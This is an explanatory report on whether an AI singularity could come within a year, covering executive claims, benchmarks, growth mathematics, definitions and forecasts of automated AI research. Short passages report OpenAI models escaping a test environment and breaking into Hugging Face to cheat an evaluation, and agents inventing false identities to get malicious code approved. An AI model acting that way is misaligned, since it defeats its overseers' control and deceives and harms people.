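# Whether AI will reach a technological singularity within a year

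## The claims made in 2026 and the background needed to judge them

A technological singularity is a point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to foresee or to predict from past trends. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, credits the futurist Ray Kurzweil with helping to popularise the word through a 2005 book, which predicted that humans and computers would merge around 2045. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had already begun. Researchers, forecasters and economists disagree about whether anything deserving the name will happen within a year, between December 2026 and the end of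 2027.

Elon Musk made the first of these claims in early January, as his AI company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. He said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and LaPresse (2026) reported that he compared it to the event horizon of a black hole. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he made a claim that is easier to check, predicting AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, or by 2027 at the latest, as quoted in The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026).

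Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He closed Google's annual developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he took the term to mean "the era that we're in". In June he added that in ten years people would recognise the foothills as such, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

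Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips on which AI runs, rejected the idea in an interview that Axios reported on 23 July. "It is made up that there's going to be a singularity," he said, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released on 25 July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk, commenting on the same events, wrote "We are in the Singularity". On 22 November, after an Anthropic researcher and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Musk posted: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in the headline of El Cronista's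 *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

All four men run or ran businesses whose value depends on what investors, customers and governments believe about AI. Fortune reported that Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February, ahead of a planned stock market listing, and Electrek (2026) interprets his AI claims as an attempt to tie Tesla, whose car sales are falling, to enthusiasm for AI. Hassabis spoke at the end of two hours of product announcements. OpenAI was preparing its own listing when Altman spoke, according to The Indian Express. Huang's interest is less obvious because he denied the claim, but Nvidia supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that he warned policymakers in the same interview against restricting AI out of fear. In September he declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches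 a capable person at all kinds of tasks) had arrived with OpenAI's model Astra. Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that critics asked about Huang's financial incentive.

A motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, and these people see models before the public does. OpenAI, for example, was briefing officials in Washington on Astra weeks before Huang's post. The vagueness of the claims is a bigger obstacle to judging them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives has defined the word. Hassabis did offer a meaning, "the era that we're in", but it is too vague to be proved wrong. Altman described progress along an exponential curve with no single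 tipping point. That sounds much like what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to call "the AI exponential", a phrase reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Two people can therefore expect the same future and still disagree about whether the singularity has arrived.

It is more useful to compare expectations about the pace of progress, and here three positions compete.

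Some forecasters expect runaway progress to begin in 2027. They think AI will take over most AI research, and that each generation of systems will then build a better successor faster than the previous one did. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

Others expect steady exponential growth, in which AI keeps improving by roughly the same percentage each year. That would still transform a great deal within a decade, but progress in 2027 would continue the trend of 2025 and 2026.

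A third camp, which includes Marcus, expects uneven progress, with AI superhuman at some tasks and poor at others for years. The weak abilities would limit what the strong ones can achieve, so no sudden break would occur.

### How developers train the models

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"). An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions the model has learned grammar, facts and a good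 deal of reasoning, because all of these help predict text.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is why companies buy hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers can raise capability by using more compute or by finding better algorithms that achieve more with the same amount. Better algorithms can come sooner, because researchers, whether human or AI, can invent one much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

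A pre-trained model only continues text. To make it good at solving problems, developers add reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the parameters so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which were trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering.

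This kind of training depends on accurate grading. If a model solves a hard problem in 3 attempts out of 100 and the grader passes only those 3, training reinforces the methods that worked. If the grader also passes 5 of the 97 failures, 5 of the 8 rewarded attempts are wrong, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line. In programming, it can run the code against a set of tests. These checks cost little and are rarely wrong, so developers can run them millions of times. No such check exists for whether a legal strategy is wise or a film script is good. Human judges are slow and expensive, and when another model does the judging, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's errors. It takes years to find out whether a new drug works or a new business succeeds.

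Even automatic checks have gaps. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on an internal evaluation by cheating.

An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. A program called a "harness" gives the model a goal and tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or stops. At its May conference, Google showed its agent software building an operating system for under $1,000. According to Albergotti, this work would once have taken teams of engineers months. Agents matter to the singularity debate because research is also a long series of such steps: writing code, running an experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next.

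### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is in effect an exam for AI, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Scores cannot rise past a maximum, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that models tend to exhaust a benchmark within one to three years. Even before then, scores near the maximum measure capability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy calculation in which a score of 95% on one test left an uncertainty of about 4 points in a model's estimated capability, compared with 0.75 points for a score further from the maximum.

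Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses these numbers so that they fit all the known results together. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

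score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. Take a benchmark with D = 150 and, for illustration, a = 0.1. A model at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, one at 170 scores 88%. Between 180 and 190 the score moves only from 95% to 98%, and at that stage harder benchmarks have to do the measuring. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a value of 150, as it explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

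Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. This linear rise means exponential growth in the ratio of marks won to marks lost on a given benchmark. The ratio equals e^(a(C − D)), so each equal gain in points multiplies it by the same factor. In the example above, 14 points multiply it by about four. If the best model now wins as many marks as it loses, the best model a year later would win about four for every one it loses, and the best model a year after that about sixteen.

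Ability in any deeper sense may not grow at that rate. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The objection is sound. A change in the slope of an ECI chart shows a change in how models perform on tests, but not, by itself, how much more they can do in a laboratory or an office.

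### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage over equal periods of time. Its doubling time T is then constant, and its value after time t is the starting value times 2^(t/T). A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiples, so 100 to 200 takes up as much height as 200 to 400. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

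Runaway progress would instead look like hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares a quantity that doubles every six months with one whose doublings take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on.

| Month | Exponential | Logarithm of exponential (base 10) | Hyperbolic | Logarithm of hyperbolic (base 10) |
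|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 141 | 2.15 | 133 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 200 | 2.30 | 200 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 283 | 2.45 | 400 | 2.60 |
| 10.5 | 336 | 2.53 | 800 | 2.90 |
| 12 | 400 | 2.60 | infinite | none |

The hyperbolic doublings add up to exactly twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Nothing physical can do that, so some limit would intervene first. The top half of the table is more useful for judging the coming year. The two columns are nearly the same for the first six months, and the hyperbolic one is behind at month three. Because measurements of AI capability are so noisy, a runaway process could be under way for some time before anyone could tell it from ordinary exponential growth. For the same reason, a few months of rapid gains do not establish that one has started.

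### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

The clearest advances are in mathematics and programming, where results are easiest to check automatically. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, announced the proof on 20 November, and OpenAI credits Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, Anthropic's best model scored below 10% in early 2026. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88% by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Agents also write software and break into computer systems. In one deliberately permissive test described by Axios, they invented false identities to try to get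 a real developer to approve malicious code. AI is less competent at everyday tasks. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg in September that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released in July, moved his old playlists from one music service to another, but that he had to supervise it for three hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, points to the lack of continual learning and compares current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk's November post that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to the physical skill of an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

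## What "singularity" means, and which meanings a single year could satisfy

In November, Musk and LeCun looked at the same mathematical proof and disagreed about whether superhuman intelligence had arrived. Their disagreement is partly about facts, such as what robots can do, and partly about what words mean. Since 1958 writers have used "singularity" for a break in human history, a chain of machines designing better machines, a limit on prediction, a merger of people with computers, and a curve that reaches infinity. In 2025 Altman added a version that involves no break. Only some of these could happen within a year, even in principle.

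### A break in history, an explosion and a limit on prediction

An early use of the word comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalls a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing faster and faster. The change seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue". This brief recollection does not mention intelligent machines. It concerns the whole human way of life, so even an astonishing laboratory result would not qualify if people went on living much as before.

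Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. Good was also answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this, although his argument depends on it to get from machines that match people to machines that outdo them.

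Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats everyone at everything, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's ability to design other machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research but hopeless at writing novels could start the explosion. Because the abilities of AI in 2026 are so uneven, it matters a great deal whether "singularity" refers to the machine or to the explosion.

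Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in a 1983 article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be intelligence greater than human, whether it came from AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. Vinge drew an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection tests possibilities in the world over generations while people can test them in their heads. A superhuman mind would have a similar advantage over people. He thought science fiction writers had felt the effect first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so 2027 lies within his range.

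Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of a singularity. He thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress. By the same standard, an economic boom driven by AI no smarter than people would not count, however fast it was. Defining a singularity by failed predictions is weak because predictions fail for many reasons, as most forecasts for 2020 did because of COVID-19. To satisfy Vinge's definition, forecasts would have to fail across many fields because AI had surpassed the people making them.

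### Kurzweil, Chalmers and Altman

In Kurzweil's singularity, as Marcus summarizes it from an interview in TIME, humans merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and become much smarter. Chalmers notes that in 2005 Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030 and the merger in 2045. If AI matched people in 2027, it would be slightly ahead of Kurzweil's timetable, but his singularity would still be a long way off.

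Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any process in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, which Chalmers himself uses, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he defines the core sense as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

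His argument for it has three steps. First, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. That will lead to "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI+ will then lead to "AI++", or superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He adds the condition that nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban gets in the way. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect nothing unusual in 2027, because Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for those two.

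Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that every system has a place on a single scale of intelligence. This assumption fits today's models poorly, because their abilities are so uneven that it is hard to say whether they rank above or below the most intelligent human.

Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers. If AI does the designing, it thinks twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + …). If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. But the argument counts only thinking time, and a chip factory takes a while to build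 no matter how fast its designers think. Vinge also doubted that speed would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce a single human insight.

Altman's version differs from all of these because it involves no sudden break. Altman (2025) begins *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and later writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit". In his account, people are amazed by each new ability, then bored by it, and then demand it. Progress follows a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical to anyone facing forwards and flat to anyone looking back.

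This is a correct description of exponential curves, but it weakens the claim that the singularity has begun. If a quantity doubles every year, each year's gain equals everything gained before it. The curve therefore looks the same from 2025 as it did from 1995, and nothing about it marks one date as the beginning.

Altman calls the use of current AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he says progress would be quite different if AI could do ten years of research in one year, or in a month. A tenfold speed-up would be measurable, but Altman does not make it a condition for using the word "singularity".

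### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by becoming infinite. Whether a growing quantity has one depends on how its growth responds to its own size. Let x be the level of AI capability, on some suitable scale, and t the time in years. The simplest assumption is that growth is proportional to the level already reached:

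dx/dt = kx

The percentage growth rate is then the constant k, and the solution is x(t) = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting level. This solution becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Now suppose that better AI also speeds up its own improvement, so that the percentage rate rises with x. A small positive number ε expresses how strongly:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

The percentage growth rate is now kx^ε. Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from time 0 to time t gives

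(x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε)) / ε = kt

and solving for x gives

x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε)

As time passes, the expression in the first pair of brackets shrinks towards zero. A number close to zero, raised to a negative power, is huge, so x becomes infinite when the expression reaches zero. That happens at

t* = 1 / (ε·k·x₀^ε)

With x₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, x becomes infinite after 2 years if ε = 0.5 and after 10 years if ε = 0.1. The table shows x over time in both cases and under ordinary exponential growth.

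| Years | Exponential (ε = 0) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 5.08 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 6.69 | 8.23 | 400 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.31 | infinite |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | none |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | none |

Any ε above zero produces a singularity in the strict sense, but the larger ε is, the sooner it would show. With ε = 0.1, the level after a year is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for an exponential, which is too small a gap to detect with today's noisy measurements. With ε = 0.5, the gap after a year is obvious.

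Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, which is 93% as long for ε = 0.1, 71% for ε = 0.5 and half as long for ε = 1, as in the earlier twelve-month example. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, uses the same ratio to describe runaway progress.

Chalmers notes that finite energy alone would keep any real process from reaching infinity, and chips, electricity or experiments would probably run short much earlier. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A hyperbola fit the growth well for part of that period but did not reliably predict where it would end. Under a famous model published in 1960, the population would be infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. Growth slowed instead, and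 demographers expect the total to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

A steep growth curve can still have enormous effects if it stops short of infinity. Thorstad, who argues that AI progress will not follow such a curve, describes a model by Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If some limit stopped the process a few days early, intelligence would still have grown about a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow that much. Thorstad therefore thinks that exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion, and that most authors who write about one have hyperbolic growth in mind.

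In one case, a graph could really reach infinity. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. The AI Futures Project suggests interpreting the horizon as a guide to when one should use the model (for tasks much shorter than the horizon) and when one should hire a human (for much longer ones). On this interpretation, if AI ever becomes better than people at tasks of every length, there is no point at which to switch to a human, and the horizon is infinite. That would be an important event, but the AI's abilities would still be finite.

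### Milestones that forecasters use instead

Forecasters who assign probabilities tend to avoid the word "singularity", and many also avoid "AGI", because similar-sounding definitions can produce very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047. The median date for machines that could fully automate every human occupation was 2116, 69 years later.

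The AI Futures Project therefore works with narrower milestones. The most important one for runaway progress is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect in 2027. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* describes it as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group's 2025 model sets two requirements. The AI must be able to replace all of a company's programmers using 5% of the company's computing power. It must also be able to match, using 1% of that power, the research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue) of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher.

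Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is broader. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and uses "AGI" to mean the same thing. In the 2025 model, the test is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. The test excludes driving and housework, so LeCun's points about cars and robots, even if correct, would not show that TED-AI was far away.

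These milestones correspond to the two halves of Good's idea. SAR covers only the ability that drives the explosion, while TED-AI comes close to the machine that is better than everyone at everything. TED-AI may well be harder to build, since it would have to make up for every remaining weakness (in vision, for example), even those that hardly matter in AI research.

Neither milestone is a singularity in itself. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A person can believe only the first. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but in other runs the acceleration fades until companies can add more computing power.

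The milestones are less exact than they look. In its earlier work, the AI Futures Project required a SAR to match a company's best researchers if they were 30 times as numerous and worked 30 times as fast. The 2025 version dropped both multipliers, so forecasts of "SAR" from before and after the change refer to different milestones. The definitions also rest on hypothetical comparisons. A company with a SAR might keep its researchers anyway, to check the AI's work or because the law required it, and outsiders would then have to rely on what the company chose to disclose. Even so, the definitions make clear what people are disputing when they disagree about whether a SAR exists.

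### What one year could show

The table sets out what someone would have to observe under each definition, and whether a single year is in principle long enough.

| Definition | What would have to be observed | Could one year show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Work, government and daily life can no longer go on in their familiar form | Only if the upheaval itself took less than a year; advances inside laboratories would not be enough |
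| Good | A machine better than everyone at all intellectual work, which designs a better machine | Yes, if the first machine came early enough to produce successors |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence exists, and forecasts in many fields fail because of it | Partly; forecasts could fail within a year, but it takes longer to tell a lasting failure from a bad year |
| Kurzweil | People become much more intelligent by connecting their brains to AI | Hardly, since people would have to develop, test and implant the devices |
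| Chalmers, loose sense | Faster technological change with unpredictable consequences | Yes, and many past years would also pass |
| Chalmers, core sense | Successive generations of AI, each built by the one before, rising to superintelligence | Yes, if each generation took weeks or a few months |
| Chalmers, strict sense | Speed and intelligence become infinite | No; at most, a year could show doubling times that shrink sharply |
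| Altman | Progress continues along a smooth exponential | Any year of continued progress would fit |
| SAR | AI alone does AI research at least as well as the best human team without AI | Yes, with access to the company's records |
| TED-AI | AI matches top experts in almost all work that people can do remotely | Yes, though testing that many jobs would take months |

The definitions easiest to satisfy within a year are the least informative. Altman's fits any year in which AI continues to improve. Chalmers's loose sense would probably have covered the first years of the railways. The core sense is demanding, but it could be met within a year because the definition doesn't specify how long a generation of AI has to last. Economists have proposed other tests based on output and wages.

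### Whether the people announcing it have defined it

Marcus's complaint about missing definitions is fair to Altman's essay, which Marcus also calls self-contradictory. Altman explains how the singularity unfolds and what it will be like to live through, but not how to tell whether it is happening in a given year. He didn't explain this in July 2026 either, when he told the podcast that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch, not very seriously, and that AI had reached another of "those decisive periods", like the one when OpenAI started ten years ago. Musk is slightly more specific. His remark about an event horizon doesn't define the singularity, but he predicts AI smarter than any human by the end of 2027, which is essentially Chalmers's AI+.

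The charge of self-contradiction is harder to sustain. Altman writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, such as family life, and will probably be wildly different in others, and those statements are compatible. The real tension is between an event horizon, which something crosses once, and a smooth curve on which no point is special. The two can still fit together, because nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, yet someone falling into a large black hole might notice nothing at the moment of crossing. On this reading, Altman is saying that nobody can turn back any more. His essay doesn't argue for that, and Marcus rejects it. Marcus says people could still switch the systems off, and he thinks mainly greed stops them. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects instead to Altman's reassurance that everything will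 be fine.

Marcus overstates his case when he adds that nobody knows what "singularity" means, since he then tries several definitions himself, including Good's. To test Good's, he uses ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and counts at most two that AI could do in August 2026. That is strong evidence that no ultraintelligent machine existed that month, but much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion was near, because by Good's argument AI would need to excel only at AI research to start one.

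People could agree on every fact about an AI company and still disagree about whether those facts amounted to a singularity. Suppose that by December 2027 AI does nearly all the research at one company, and models there are improving three times as fast as in 2024. Most people's jobs have changed little, and no robot can tidy a kitchen. The company has its SAR, and Altman would say that the singularity is proceeding gently. Someone who follows Chalmers's core sense would say that it may have started, but no superintelligence has appeared. Kurzweil's definition would be no closer to being met.

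Altman sees no single tipping point, and Marcus doubts there will be one "magic moment" that later generations call the singularity. Yet Altman concludes that the singularity is here, while Marcus concludes that it isn't and probably won't be this decade. They also disagree about how capable AI is, but agreeing on that would settle only part of their dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting time, but still finds it useful to identify a point where it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. He also lists some things people may mean when they give a date: a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the automation of AI research, or the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A forecaster who says 2027 and another who says 2032 may therefore expect the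 same course of events, if the first is thinking of automated research and the second of factories.

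## The case that runaway progress begins in 2027

Forecasters who expect runaway progress in 2027 argue that AI already speeds up AI research, and by a growing amount. If this continues, AI will soon do the research without human help. A company could then run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, each working faster than a person, and have them build AI that beats experts at nearly everything.

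Lifland and colleagues base their claim that AI already speeds up research mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8, or about 1.74). They use 1.2 for May 2026, which would mean that the effect grew a great deal in half a year.

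Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than researchers working 1.7 times as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish running on the company's chips. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which people would have to work about seven times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress 1.6-fold.

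The last step of the argument has the least direct evidence, because no company yet has a fully automated researcher. A SAR would be software, so its owner could copy it, run it day and night, and put it to work on its own successor. Zvi Mowshowitz expects TED-AI to follow quickly for this reason. The step assumes that skill at AI research is enough to remove a model's weaknesses in other fields.

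### Research taste

Companies still need human researchers largely because people have better research taste, which many forecasters treat as the main thing AI lacks. Taste matters because chips are scarce. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month and 5 of them lead to an improvement. If the chips are already busy, adding programmers or coding agents will not raise that number. But a researcher who chooses experiments well enough that 15 succeed would triple the company's progress with the same chips. An AI with excellent taste could therefore speed up research even if nobody built another data centre.

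P-Zero Research designed the TasteVal benchmark to measure part of this skill. It compares models with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt, and scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the result, along with mathematical proofs that looked creative, when he moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027.

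TasteVal tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, but not how well it chooses problems, which is arguably where taste matters most. The human baseline is also small, with as few as two experts on some tasks. The benchmark is good evidence that models can do a well-defined piece of research cheaply, but it doesn't show whether they can choose what to research next.

### The forecast of 10 November

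The AI Futures Project published its forecast five days after METR's report. All of its authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their timelines shortened abruptly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader and most bullish author, had previously given SAR a 50% chance before 2029. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

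They used several methods, and they name METR's report as the biggest single reason. They say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

| Method | What it extends or simulates | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Growth in researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
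| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing amount of uplift that each extra point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software that is assumed to run away | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

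The research taste method estimates when AI's taste will reach the level a SAR needs, assuming that the recent pace of improvement continues without accelerating. The exact date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters, but it falls in the third quarter of 2027 either way. The early date comes entirely from the recent trend, which is steeper than the historical one.

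Labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain how an extrapolation of this kind works for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time, the wait is

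t = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. The November calculation extrapolates the uplift that researchers report for their work as a whole, and reaches SAR in mid-2028. The group thinks that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, but also that people may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

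The automation method starts from Anthropic's graph of how the share of research tasks at different levels of automation has changed over time. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended it and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. This kind of extrapolation is least reliable near full automation, because the tasks still left to people may be the hardest to automate. The last tenth could then take longer than the tenth before it.

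Using the ECI method, the group infers that each recent point on the index has multiplied research uplift by more than earlier points did, and it projects that increase in a straight line. If researchers' estimates of their own uplift are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the recent rise is steeper and SAR arrives in July.

The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress many times, each time with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves. The group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these reach SAR by February 2027. In the typical run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because most runs that reach 1.7-fold in November were below 1.2-fold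 in May and so were climbing faster.

The extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and automation levels all leave out how partly automated research would speed up the remaining progress. If this feedback is strong, their dates are too late. The ECI method includes the effect of better models on uplift but not the effect of uplift on the next models. The full model simulates both effects, which partly explains its early date. Davidson's model does too, but it gives 2027 only on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress.

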